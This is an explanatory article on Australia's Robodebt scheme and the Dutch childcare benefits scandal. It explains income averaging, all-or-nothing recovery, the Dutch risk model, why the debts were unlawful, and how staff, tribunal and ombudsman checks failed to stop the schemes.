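# Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal: mass harm from automated decisions

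## The two benefit systems and the question of scale

In Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, government agencies demanded money back from very large numbers of benefit recipients without a lawful or fair basis. Both practices ran for years and ended within weeks of each other in late 2019. People now cite both in arguments about automated decisions, which are decisions about a person that software makes, or effectively determines, by applying fixed rules or a statistical model. But software played quite different roles in the two countries, and some of the worst harm in the Netherlands did not depend on software.

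Robodebt is the popular name for a programme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to November 2019 to recover suspected overpayments of income support, which it paid under the name Centrelink. The department compared the earnings recipients had reported with figures employers had sent to the Australian Taxation Office. Because the two sets of figures covered different periods, the department divided income reported for a long period evenly across fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each, a method called income averaging. It then issued debts to recipients who could not explain a discrepancy. The federal government later admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging alone. By then it had asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, according to the summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth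 of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved a first class-action settlement. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, made 57 recommendations in its *Report* (2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department while the scheme was on its way to Cabinet and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. In June 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" and approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million.

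The Dutch scandal (the *toeslagenaffaire*) concerns a childcare benefit that the Benefits department of the Tax and Customs Administration awards, pays and recovers. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that officials accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often over small administrative errors. Under all-or-nothing recovery, the tax authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit when part of the required payment or proof was missing. It also gave many parents an "intent or gross negligence" label (*opzet/grove schuld*), which denied them an ordinary payment plan. A risk classification model scored applications by their estimated risk of being incorrect, and the scores helped determine whose papers officials examined. A parliamentary committee set out the affair in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020),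 and the cabinet resigned the following month. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) (roughly, "blind to people and the law"), blamed all three branches of government, including the courts.

| Year | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | | Childcare benefit and the general law on means-tested benefits take effect |
| 2013 | | After a gang defrauds other benefits, the tax authority steps up checks and forms a special anti-fraud team |
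| 2014 | Government lawyers warn that averaging may not fit the law | |
| 2015 | A Cabinet committee approves the scheme in March and a pilot begins | |
| 2016 | The online version starts in July | The risk model uses applicants' nationality, from March at the latest |
| 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports in April | The National Ombudsman reports in August on the treatment of 232 families |
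| 2019 | In November the government stops raising debts on averaging alone | In October the highest administrative court ends all-or-nothing recovery |
| 2020 | The government promises to cancel and refund averaged debts | The data protection authority finds the risk model discriminatory; parliament's first inquiry reports |
| 2021 | The Federal Court approves the first settlement | The cabinet resigns |
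| 2023–24 | The Royal Commission reports in July 2023 | Parliament's second inquiry reports in February 2024 |
| 2026 | The anti-corruption findings and the second settlement | |

Income averaging and all-or-nothing recovery each continued for more than two years after an ombudsman's report. In Australia, most reviews came after the first wave of criticism. The government later counted 220,439 reviews in the online phase before 2017 and 928,751 in the two renamed phases that followed.

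### A fortnight in Australia, a year in the Netherlands

Australian working-age payments depend on income in each fortnight. Recipients report what they earned, online or by telephone, and a computer works out the payment for that fortnight. The legal rule behind this is the Social Security Act 1991, under which, as Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, explain, officials must calculate entitlement from fortnightly and not annual income. (The four worked for the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. Their view in July 2017 that Robodebt's debts were accurate on the available information has not survived, but their account of the rules and procedures is still useful.)

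The short accounting period suits the purpose of the payment, which is to help people when they lack money. A shop assistant who earns well over the summer and then loses the job may be entitled to a full payment from March onwards. The tax office, however, holds figures for what an employer paid over a financial year or another period the employer indicated. If the work was uneven, averaging a yearly total will produce a mismatch with the recipient's fortnightly reports, even when both are correct. The Federal Court of Australia observed that many people on income support have casual, part-time or intermittent work.

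Averaging was lawful in some cases. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a digest of the Royal Commission's findings, describes it as legitimate where other evidence showed that the average reflected the person's real income, for instance where the recipient confirmed earning a steady wage. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used it, and usually with the recipient's agreement. The legal problem arose when the department treated the average as sufficient evidence by itself.

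The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, based on an estimate of each parent's income and childcare costs for the year, and settled the final amount afterwards. Parents whose income turned out higher than expected had to repay some of the benefit, even when no one had done anything wrong. Parents also had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment set the conditions and the method of calculation, while the tax authority, which belongs to the Ministry of Finance, handled the applications and the debts.

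According to the Dutch House of Representatives, the tax authority worked with an inadequate computer system until 2011 and could check claims only after awarding the benefit, sometimes as long as five years later. The law also gave officials no general way to spare a family in an extreme case. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on bills, had recommended a hardship clause that would let the tax authority depart from the standard rules. The cabinet declined, arguing in effect that the tax authority had to operate like a machine because it handled so many payments, and that exceptions would get in the way. Parliament considered a clause but passed the law without one.

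Under both systems, people could have to account for money they had received years earlier. Australian recipients sometimes had to produce payslips up to six financial years old, from employers who might no longer exist, and Meers and colleagues found that nobody had warned them to keep such records. But the errors were opposite. The Australian department used a yearly income figure to work out what someone had earned in a fortnight, while Dutch officials let a fault in one part of a year decide a family's entitlement for the whole year.

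### What software did and what officials did

The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from an inquiry into artificial intelligence, uses the term broadly to cover software that makes a final decision, recommends one, guides an official through the relevant law or automates part of the fact-finding. A coarser division is more helpful for the two scandals, because a legal safeguard written for one arrangement can easily fail to cover another.

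Software may make the decision. It does this when it calculates a routine fortnightly payment in Australia, which is mostly harmless because the calculation starts from income that the recipient has just reported. Robodebt also belongs mainly in this category. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) reproduces the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the department calculated and notified debts in the online phase. People did take part at other points. The pilot relied on manual work, and when the online component failed, the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

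Robodebt used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. Its software divided a person's income by a number of fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported, and calculated a debt from the difference. Automation mattered because it let the department do this hundreds of thousands of times without anyone opening the files.

In automated selection, software instead chooses which cases officials examine, and the officials formally decide the outcome. The Dutch risk classification model worked this way and, unlike anything in Robodebt, used machine learning. Its developers trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and it scored applications using several dozen indicators. Officials then checked the high-scoring applications by hand and could ask the parents for further documents. The scores exposed some families to scrutiny that others escaped, although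 a score did not by itself take money from anyone. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality had been discriminatory.

Officials can also apply a rigid rule without software. All-or-nothing recovery was such a rule. If a parent had failed to pay some of the personal contribution, officials set the allowance at zero and the parent had to repay everything received. Administrative courts upheld the practice for years. The tax authority could also find parents without a risk score. In many cases it suspected a childcare organisation of fraud and stopped the benefits of all the parents who used it before investigating them individually.

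The Dutch case therefore combined automated selection with rigid rules that people applied by hand, so it would be a mistake to call the whole affair an algorithm scandal. A law that forbids software to make certain decisions alone might have stopped Robodebt's online phase, but it would have done far less to stop a Dutch official who read a file, found a payment missing and reclaimed the whole year's benefits.

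### When many small decisions add up

Meers and colleagues report that before Robodebt the department had enough staff to investigate about 20,000 income discrepancies a year. The online system sent out about 20,000 letters a week, and the department expected to make about 783,000 assessments in the financial year 2016–17, which would have taken officers 39 years at the old pace. The average debt was modest by the standards of public finance, at about A$4,070 a person based on the court's totals. This raises the question of whether the total should trigger human review even when each decision looks too small to need it.

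Human review, in the sense that the inquiries' findings call for, means that a person examines a case with the relevant evidence, enough time and the authority to change the result. This includes an officer who obtains payslips from an employer and can drop a proposed debt because of them, but not a clerk who only posts the letter.

The number of cases matters more when errors are systematic than when they are random. If an officer misreads a file, the mistake affects that case, and an appeal can correct it. A systematic error is in a shared rule or model, so it repeats in every case that meets the same conditions. In 2014, before Robodebt launched, the department's own analysis showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts officers had calculated manually. Some of the differences may have been small, but the finding was about the method, so it applied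 to everyone whose debt would be calculated that way. Appeals are a poor remedy for this kind of error. Beach recounts that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected averaging in numerous individual cases, but the department kept using it for everyone else.

Expanding a method can also make it worse. The Royal Commission noted, in a passage in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, that officers had already reviewed about 20,000 files for each year, and that these had probably yielded most of the real overpayments. The hundreds of thousands of remaining files were weaker cases, but the department assumed that so many discrepancies must include many debts.

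Existing safeguards mostly rely on an individual-effect test, a legal test of how seriously one decision affects one person. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Witnesses before the Parliament of Australia similarly wanted human involvement most where a decision could significantly affect a person's rights or wellbeing. A scale threshold would instead require a human decision or stronger safeguards once a programme's total reach or expected harm passes a set level. A legislature might, for example, bar agencies from issuing more than 10,000 automated debt notices a year until officials have checked a random sample by hand.

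Such a threshold may not be needed. For someone living on income support, A$4,070 may be several months' rent. The Dutch demands could be far larger. In the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision presents*, the chair of the 2024 inquiry spoke of letters telling people to repay €125,000 in a short period. An individual-effect test that took proper account of the recipient's means might have covered both programmes without counting cases. High volume is also the usual argument for automation, and the Dutch cabinet used it to argue against a hardship clause. Anyone who proposes a scale threshold has to explain why high volume should count in favour of human involvement.

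One possible answer is to rely on human judgement in programme-level decisions, which are decisions to adopt, expand or stop a rule that an agency will apply to many people. One person with the right evidence can examine such a rule, whereas nobody could examine 783,000 files. But ministers did make a decision of this kind in Australia. The Expenditure Review Committee of Cabinet approved Robodebt on 25 March 2015, based on a proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. A requirement for ministerial approval alone would therefore have been met. To work as a safeguard, it would also have had to ensure that ministers saw the 95% figure and the lawyers' warning before they approved the scheme.

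## How Robodebt turned yearly income into debts

Income averaging, which the proposal to Cabinet had left out, went on to produce most of the debts. Most of the other steps were older. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman at the time, describes them. The Department of Human Services had been comparing its records with the tax office's since 2004, and each year it found about 300,000 discrepancies. Officers investigated only those with the highest risk. They asked the recipient for payslips, and if that failed they used legal powers to get fortnightly payroll records from the employer. They could use averaging only after trying every other way to find the actual income. The department warned in its guidelines that averaging over 12 months could give the wrong answer if someone had worked for only part of the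 year.

Under Robodebt, the department still matched data but stopped asking employers for the missing evidence. Recipients now had to supply it themselves, and if they didn't, the department used the average.

### From the tax record to the letter

Each year the department sent the tax office a file with the names, birth dates and past addresses of people who had received income support. The tax office found them in its records and returned the pay their employers had reported. Software then cleaned the data and ignored differences that were probably harmless, such as an employer's name appearing with and without "Pty Ltd". It dropped small discrepancies and ranked the rest by size and by how long the person had received income support.

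Someone who had correctly declared wages from "Maccas" could wrongly appear to have a second, undeclared job at McDonald's. Previously, an officer would have resolved this by looking up the business or phoning the recipient.

The dates of employment caused a deeper problem because employers could report them loosely. Glenn gives the example of a student who works two weeks in each holiday. The employer may report one period from the first day to the last, without showing the months in between when the student earned nothing.

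When a discrepancy passed the filters, the software sent a letter by post or to the person's account on myGov, the government's online portal. The letter gave the tax office's figure and asked the person to go online within 21 days to "confirm" it. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officials deliberately left out the compliance team's telephone number so that people would have to respond online. They also worded the letters as demands ("You need to tell us"), but issued them without using the statutory powers to require information. Many of the people had stopped receiving benefits years earlier, and the department wrote to the last address it had.

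### Confirming, correcting or not replying

Recipients could go online and enter their pay for each fortnight. If the entries were complete and plausible, the software used them, and Glenn concluded that it could then calculate a debt accurately. The department averaged the tax figure across fortnights when someone did not reply, left some fortnights blank, or gave figures that it considered unreasonable and could not verify. It also did this when someone simply agreed that the yearly total was right.

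That last case affected people who were trying to cooperate. One man, whom Glenn calls Mr S, had worked casual shifts as a security guard in 2011–12 and said he had claimed benefit only when he had no work. He confirmed the tax office's figure because it was correct for the year, and received a debt of A$3,777.43. He had no payslips and the employer had closed. After he asked for a reassessment and entered more detail about his income, the department reduced the debt to zero. Another recipient, Ms D, had her payslips and a diary of her working hours but could not work out how to enter them. Her debt fell from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21 once an officer used the payslips.

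Glenn observed that the department had in effect moved complex fact-finding from its own staff to the individual. This amounted to reversing the burden of proof, because the department now presumed an overpayment and the recipient, who could not compel an employer to hand over records, had to disprove it. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. Some people did not want to approach a former employer because they had parted badly or would have had to reveal that they had been on benefits.

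### A simplified example

Suppose a person earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then receives benefit for 13 fortnights with no earnings. The person reports all of this correctly. The employer reports A$13,000 for the whole financial year. Averaging that total over 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing.

Assume also that a recipient may earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and that each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. The calculation then runs:

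- Income above the free amount: A$500 − A$150 = A$350
- Supposed overpayment per fortnight: A$350 × 0.5 = A$175
- Supposed debt: 13 × A$175 = A$2,275
- With a 10 per cent penalty: A$2,502.50

The person owes nothing. If they had earned the same A$13,000 at A$500 every fortnight, the average would have matched their reports and Robodebt would not have raised a debt. The table compares four people with the same yearly income. The amounts exclude the penalty.

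| Earnings over the year | Fortnights on benefit | Income reported while on benefit | True overpayment | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$1,000 in fortnights 1–13, then nothing | 14–26 | Correct | None | A$2,275 |
| A$500 in every fortnight | 14–26 | Correct | None | None |
| A$500 in every fortnight | 14–26 | Reported none | A$2,275 | A$2,275 |
| A$1,000 in fortnights 1–13, then nothing | All 26 | Reported none | A$5,525 | A$4,550 |

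The people in the first and third rows have the same yearly income, so they receive identical debts, although one reported honestly and the other concealed a steady wage. Averaging can also favour the recipient, as in the fourth row, and Glenn found that this had happened in some cases.

The calculation depended heavily on the employment dates in the tax record. If the employer in the first row had reported that the job ended after 13 fortnights, the software would have put A$1,000 in each of those fortnights and nothing in the rest, and there would have been no false debt. A recipient whom Glenn calls Ms H had left a job in November 2010, but the tax record showed her working there for the whole financial year. Her debt of A$5,874.53 was eventually reduced to zero.

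The real income tests were more complicated than the example. Different payments had their own rate calculators, and recipients could have working credits or, if they were students, an income bank, which let them earn more in some fortnights before losing benefit. The A$150 and 50 cents are round figures that illustrate the mechanism and should not be read as the thresholds of any actual payment.

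The typical recipient probably did not have steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a professor who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially unlikely to have stable earnings across a tax year, because the tax and academic years do not coincide. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time that officials "can't possibly have done that".

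### The penalty and the recovery

After calculating a debt, the software generated a notice that gave the amount to pay but didn't explain how it was calculated. The software often added 10 per cent, which the department called a recovery fee. The Social Security Act allowed this fee where a debt arose because someone had refused or failed to provide required information, or had knowingly or recklessly provided false information. People with a reasonable excuse were exempt.

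In the first online version, the software added the fee if a recipient didn't reply or answered that no personal factors had affected their ability to declare their income accurately. Someone who had declared everything correctly might well give that answer. The department's first letters, in July 2016, warned of the fee but didn't mention the exemption.

The department could collect debts in several ways. If people still on benefit did not agree to a repayment plan within 28 days, it automatically began withholding part of their payments, according to the Royal Commission extracts in Self Employed Australia. Former recipients could face private debt collectors. The department could also issue a garnishee notice, which orders a third party to hand over money it holds for or owes to the debtor. Software generated the vast majority of these notices, which the department used to take tax refunds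 and bank savings. Officials could also stop a debtor from leaving the country.

The department promised improvements after the first complaints. Glenn reported in April 2017 that the department now sent the first letters by registered post, allowed 28 days for a reply, and no longer automatically charged the fee to people who had not made contact. The department also said it would not send an unanswered debt to collectors until it was satisfied that the person had received the notice and was ignoring it.

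Deanna Amato's case suggests how little this could change. In 2012 Amato was studying full-time and received Austudy, a payment for students, for five fortnights. She also worked for a café company during that financial year. Her lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid later challenged the debt in the Federal Court. *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (Brumby-Rendell, 2019) argues for her side, but takes its account of events largely from a statement of facts that both sides had agreed.

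The department divided Amato's yearly pay from the café by the number of days in the year, multiplied the result by 14, and used that figure in place of the fortnightly amounts she had reported. This produced a debt of A$2,924.28, more than the A$2,882.20 of Austudy she had received. The calculation wrongly included a fortnight for which the department had not paid her. A penalty of A$291.10 brought the demand to A$3,215.38.

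She knew nothing about it. The first registered letter, in September 2017, went to an address she had left about three years earlier, and the second came back marked "return to sender". The department kept writing to the same address for the next year. Officers phoned three times and left two messages, but neither message seems to have mentioned a debt. In September 2018 the department took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87, and she did not learn why until January 2019. When she complained, an officer removed the extra fortnight but kept the rest of the debt, with a smaller penalty.

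After Amato sued, the department used its legal powers to get records from her employer and her bank. The records showed that the department had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight but underpaid her by A$485.16 over the whole period.

### What the pilots showed before the rollout

The department could have foreseen how often it would end up averaging people's income. In 2015 it ran a two-stage pilot in which staff carried out the process by hand for about 2,600 recipients. Glenn reports that 69.6 per cent of the reviews ended in a debt, with an average debt of A$2,546.21. Only 40 per cent of people made contact after the first letter, and half of those agreed to proceed with the tax office's figures.

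The Royal Commission found these results alarming and concluded that, at full scale, 60 per cent of the planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they rested on averaging. This matches the share of people who had not made contact, so the Commission appears to have assumed that nearly every unanswered letter would lead to a debt, which may make its estimate slightly too high. But the estimate also seems to leave out the people who replied and accepted the yearly figure, another 20 per cent of the total. Across both groups, about four in five reviews in the pilot relied on the tax office's figures.

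Only about 2 per cent of people in the pilot appealed. A low appeal rate is weak evidence that debts are correct when most people have not answered the first letter and may not understand how their debt was calculated, though officials could have found it reassuring.

Earlier tests had also indicated problems with averaging. In November 2014, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, officials applied averaging to cases from 2010–11, and it produced an overpayment in 94 per cent of them. When officers investigated discrepancies by hand between 2007 and 2010, between 74 and 83 per cent led to a debt. A planning document from December 2014 recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06 per cent. These records are hard to reconcile with the department's statement to Glenn in February 2017 that it had not modelled how many debts averaging would make too high or too low.

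About 20 per cent of people contacted under the online system turned out to have no debt, a similar share to before. Glenn took some reassurance from this and objected when critics called it an error rate. Glenn was right, because the figure counted people whose explanations had cleared them. Someone who never saw the letter could not be among them, so the figure also could not show that the remaining debts were accurate.

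The department first targeted 866,857 discrepancies from the three financial years between 2010 and 2013 and expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion. The government later added the years up to 2018. From July 2015 staff reviewed 100,000 cases by hand, already averaging income when recipients did not respond. The online system opened to about 1,000 people in July 2016, and in September the department began sending 20,000 notices a week. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* reports that the department had not properly evaluated the pilot or the manual phase, and had not tested the online screens with users, which it planned to do in 2017.

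By 27 January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging, according to the department's figures. This was close to the four in five that the pilot implied.

### Why the debts were unlawful

Under the Social Security Act, an overpayment is a debt "if, and only if" a provision of the Act makes it one. The relevant provision covers payments to which the recipient was not entitled. For Austudy, officials calculate entitlement by subtracting an amount that depends on the person's income in a fortnight from the maximum rate for that fortnight. So to claim a debt, the department needed grounds for believing that someone had earned more in a particular fortnight than they had reported. A yearly total does not provide those grounds unless other evidence shows that the income was steady.

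Officials knew of the problem in 2014 but disagreed about whether the law allowed averaging. In October an employee of the Department of Human Services wrote a short summary concluding that it did and that only current policy prevented it. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, took the opposite view. Its advice of 7 November, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes, called the method flawed because the law required a fortnightly assessment. The adviser could not see how an official could validly determine a debt this way, or how the government could defend one in a tribunal or court, especially when it had the power to ask employers for the real figures.

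The legal advice that followed on 18 December was much more cautious. It was a single sentence to the effect that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". That wording leaves room for doubt on its own, but together with the policy advice it should at least have led someone to ask for a fuller opinion. Instead, officials ticked a checklist in a draft of the proposal from the same month to confirm that they had assessed the legal risk and that no legislation was required. The anti-corruption investigators found no evidence that anyone had consulted a lawyer in the Department of Human Services about it.

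The old guidelines treated averaging as a last resort and required officers to approach the employer first, which they did not do under Robodebt. The best defence of the practice was that the department still averaged only as a last resort. An in-house lawyer at Social Services advised in early 2017 that it could do so when someone had been given the chance to provide information and had not taken it. This argument has some merit, since an agency cannot wait forever for people who ignore its letters, but the lawyer cited no legislation or case law. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz reached the opposite conclusion in a draft advice. The department did not have the draft finalised and did not act on it.

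In Amato's case, the Commonwealth argued that officers could infer from her silence that she did not dispute the averaged figures. Brumby-Rendell replied that Amato's silence showed only that she had not contacted the department, and that officials could not presume a debt because someone had failed to disprove it. The submissions contrasted social security debts with income tax. Parliament has made a tax assessment notice conclusive evidence of the amount, except in proceedings where the taxpayer challenges it, but it gave no such force to a notice of a social security debt. Courts had held since the 1980s that an official must determine that a debt exists before trying to recover it.

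Other parts of the Act supported the same conclusion. Parliament had expressly allowed officials to spread certain kinds of income, including some lump sums, over longer periods, but had made no such general rule for wages. It had also limited one power to demand information from former recipients to matters less than 13 weeks old, but Robodebt in effect required people to account for income from years before.

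The government did not defend the method at a hearing. In an earlier case, brought by Madeleine Masterton, the government's lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging could not establish the debt. The department then recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal counsel, who advised in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had reported. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report*, the government announced on 19 November that it would stop using averaged income to raise debts without other proof.

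Eight days later, Justice Davies of the Federal Court made orders that both sides in Amato's case had agreed to. According to the Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court*, the central point was that the decision-maker could not have been satisfied that Amato owed the alleged amount. The government also conceded that the penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were unlawful. In *I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice* (2019), Victoria Legal Aid welcomed the result as an admission that the averaging itself was unlawful, not merely inaccurate. But because the parties had agreed, the judge did not have to rule on their competing arguments, and the orders dealt only with Amato's debt.

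The Federal Court of Australia described the defect in more general terms when it approved the class-action settlement in 2021. It declared that a debt decision was invalid if four conditions all held: the benefit depended on fortnightly income; the Commonwealth assumed that the person had earned more in a fortnight than they reported; it reached that assumption by averaging tax data over a longer period; and it relied on those data alone, without evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate or other support for the assumption. Under this wording, officials could still average the income of the person in the third row of the table, who earned A$500 every fortnight and reported none of it, but they would first need evidence that the wage had been steady.

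## How human checks were removed from Robodebt, and why the remaining ones failed

The Federal Court made its orders in Amato's case more than four and a half years after Cabinet approved Robodebt. During that time, staff, tribunal members, the Ombudsman's office and an outside law firm all raised problems with averaging, and some of them identified the legal fault exactly. Most of them lacked the power to stop the programme, and the people who could stop it either defended it or did not get all the facts.

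### The work that had to go

The old procedure was full human review. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year and could get payroll records from employers. From September 2016 the department sent as many notices in a week as it had previously reviewed files in a year, according to the Royal Commission's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

The Department of Human Services could not have kept investigating each case manually at the volume it planned. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports from the anti-corruption investigation that the department planned about 867,000 reviews but had the resources for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year. Mark Withnell, the department's general manager responsible for business integrity, helped to develop the scheme. The investigators found he knew it would be "physically and economically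 untenable" for officers to investigate each case and average income only as a last resort.

The budget figures also left little money for staff time. The government expected the whole package of welfare compliance measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The forecast gross savings of A$1.1 billion from the first three years of data work out at roughly A$1,270 per review. The Royal Commission concluded that the savings depended on most cases being completed entirely online, with as little involvement from department staff as possible. This was why officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters. They also told compliance officers to direct recipients to the website.

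The savings never reached the forecast because the department had overestimated the number of debts and their average size, and had to pay temporary staff to deal with enquiries. Hiring them did not restore the old step of getting payroll records from employers.

### Warnings from staff

Centrelink employees saw the errors early. On 10 January 2017 Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, learned that a long-serving employee had spoken to a journalist. The employee described colleagues' warnings that computer matching would lead to incorrect debts. According to the Royal Commission extracts in Self Employed Australia, Tudge dictated comments for the journalist less than 15 minutes later, and none of them dealt with incorrect debts.

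A whistleblower's account, which the Royal Commission also examined, listed five faults. The system counted some income twice, included income that it should have ignored, miscalculated what the department had paid people, and added the recovery fee where it didn't apply. The fifth fault was that the instructions to staff made errors harder to correct, in particular by preventing officers from checking the automated result against evidence that the recipient or employer had already provided. If this is accurate, someone who had sent in payslips years earlier could receive a debt that contradicted them, and the officer handling the case would have had to ignore the payslips.

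The department publicly dismissed the whistleblower's claims as incorrect, although it had recognised that it needed a manual check. The Royal Commission considered that the new check tacitly confirmed that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

Part of the problem was that managers measured success by the number of completed reviews and the money saved, and a false debt could count towards both. Throughout 2016 senior managers put staff under intense pressure to deliver, and briefings to the minister described great success without mentioning staff concerns or system faults. But better briefings might not have been enough. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to Tudge in December 2016 to explain that averaging was producing inaccurate debts. The Royal Commission found that Tudge knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate notices,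 including through averaging. In its view, the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt at the start of 2017. Ministers instead defended it in the media and insisted that the system had not changed.

The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department alleged that they owed debts. It found that these deaths may have prompted internal reviews of those cases, but did not lead either department to review how it was raising debts.

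### Tribunal members corrected cases but not the rule

A recipient who disputed a debt could ask the department for an internal review and then apply to the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. First-tier hearings were private, the recipient was normally the only party present, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. Between 2016 and 2022, members made 431 first-tier decisions that questioned the use of averaging to prove income or a debt, and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by the judge who then headed the tribunal (Kyrou, 2024).

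About four in five of these decisions therefore went against the method. The count includes decisions made after 2019, so some may have come after the government gave up averaging. The 431 decisions are also very few for a programme of this size, about one for every thousand people with a Robodebt. Recipients had trouble even working out what to appeal against, because the department's documents didn't show how it had calculated the debt.

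One of the decisions set out the legal fault in full. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He had required the department to make submissions on specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, left two of the questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Its lawyers later decided there were no grounds to appeal.

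The department accepted the result for that recipient and went on averaging for everyone else. It justified this by saying that not every tribunal member had rejected the method, which was true, as the 114 decisions show, and no first-tier decision bound other members. But the department could have settled the disagreement by appealing to the second tier, which usually published its decisions. Kyrou quotes a recommendation from May 2018 against appealing one case because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach. The Royal Commission concluded that the lack of an appeal had shielded the Department of Social Services from bad publicity, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

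The department also failed to tell the tribunal about Carney's decision in later cases, which Kyrou says it should have done as a model litigant. The secretary of Social Services had a legal duty to take due account of relevant tribunal decisions but never learned of the adverse ones. Those decisions apparently didn't influence Human Services' internal reviews either. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the reviews, told the Royal Commission that she had never read the key 2017 ruling, as reported in The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

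A tribunal member can set aside one person's debt, but stopping the rule behind it requires someone who sees the same fault across many cases and has the authority to change what happens in all of them. Appeals can make this harder. Whenever the department corrected a debt, it removed the chance of a binding judgment, because the person with the best reason to keep fighting no longer had that reason. The department tried this in Madeleine Masterton's Federal Court case by recalculating her debt to zero.

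Until 2015 the Administrative Review Council monitored how Australian federal agencies made decisions and recommended improvements. It might have connected the cases, but the government stopped funding it in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt. The Royal Commission concluded that the council could have monitored the first-tier decisions, investigated the department's conduct and reported to the Attorney-General. Kyrou thinks it would probably have called publicly for the scheme to end. That seems plausible, although someone would first have had to show the council the unpublished decisions, and the government could have rejected its advice.

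### The Ombudsman asked twice

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was in a better position to stop the rule because it could investigate the whole programme. It did so in early 2017, asking whether averaging was legal as well as whether the website worked. Social Services could have answered the legal question from its 2014 policy and legal advice.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled or attempted to mislead the Ombudsman in two responses. The first, on 23 February, left out the 2014 legal advice. The Ombudsman did receive new in-house advice that averaging was permissible as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this advice was incorrect and resulted from pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. When the Ombudsman asked again for earlier advice, Social Services sent the 2014 document on 1 March, but falsely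 claimed that Human Services had since changed its plans, that legislation was therefore no longer necessary, and that the 2014 lawyers had been advising on a different proposal.

The plan had let recipients correct the tax office's figures from the beginning, but this was presented as an adjustment. Even if it had been one, it would not have answered the objection lawyers raised in 2014.

So the Ombudsman's office had both pieces of advice before it reported, and could see that they conflicted. Officials had deceived it, but it could still have asked for an independent opinion or told the public that the legal position was in doubt. The Royal Commission, which called the explanation "uncompelling", found that the Ombudsman had instead decided not to question in the report whether legislation authorised averaging. Human Services employees also contributed a good deal to the text. The April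 2017 report criticised the letters and the online system but concluded that the department's business rules accurately reflected the law.

The Ombudsman's report made the scheme harder to challenge. The department had paused the online system in January to make improvements and, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, resumed it after the report. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the Ombudsman as proof that Robodebt was legal, including when responding to academics and to a Senate committee that had made adverse findings. The Ombudsman raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, but the department replied that it was using the best available evidence. It then persuaded the Ombudsman's office to leave the issue out of a follow-up report in 2019.

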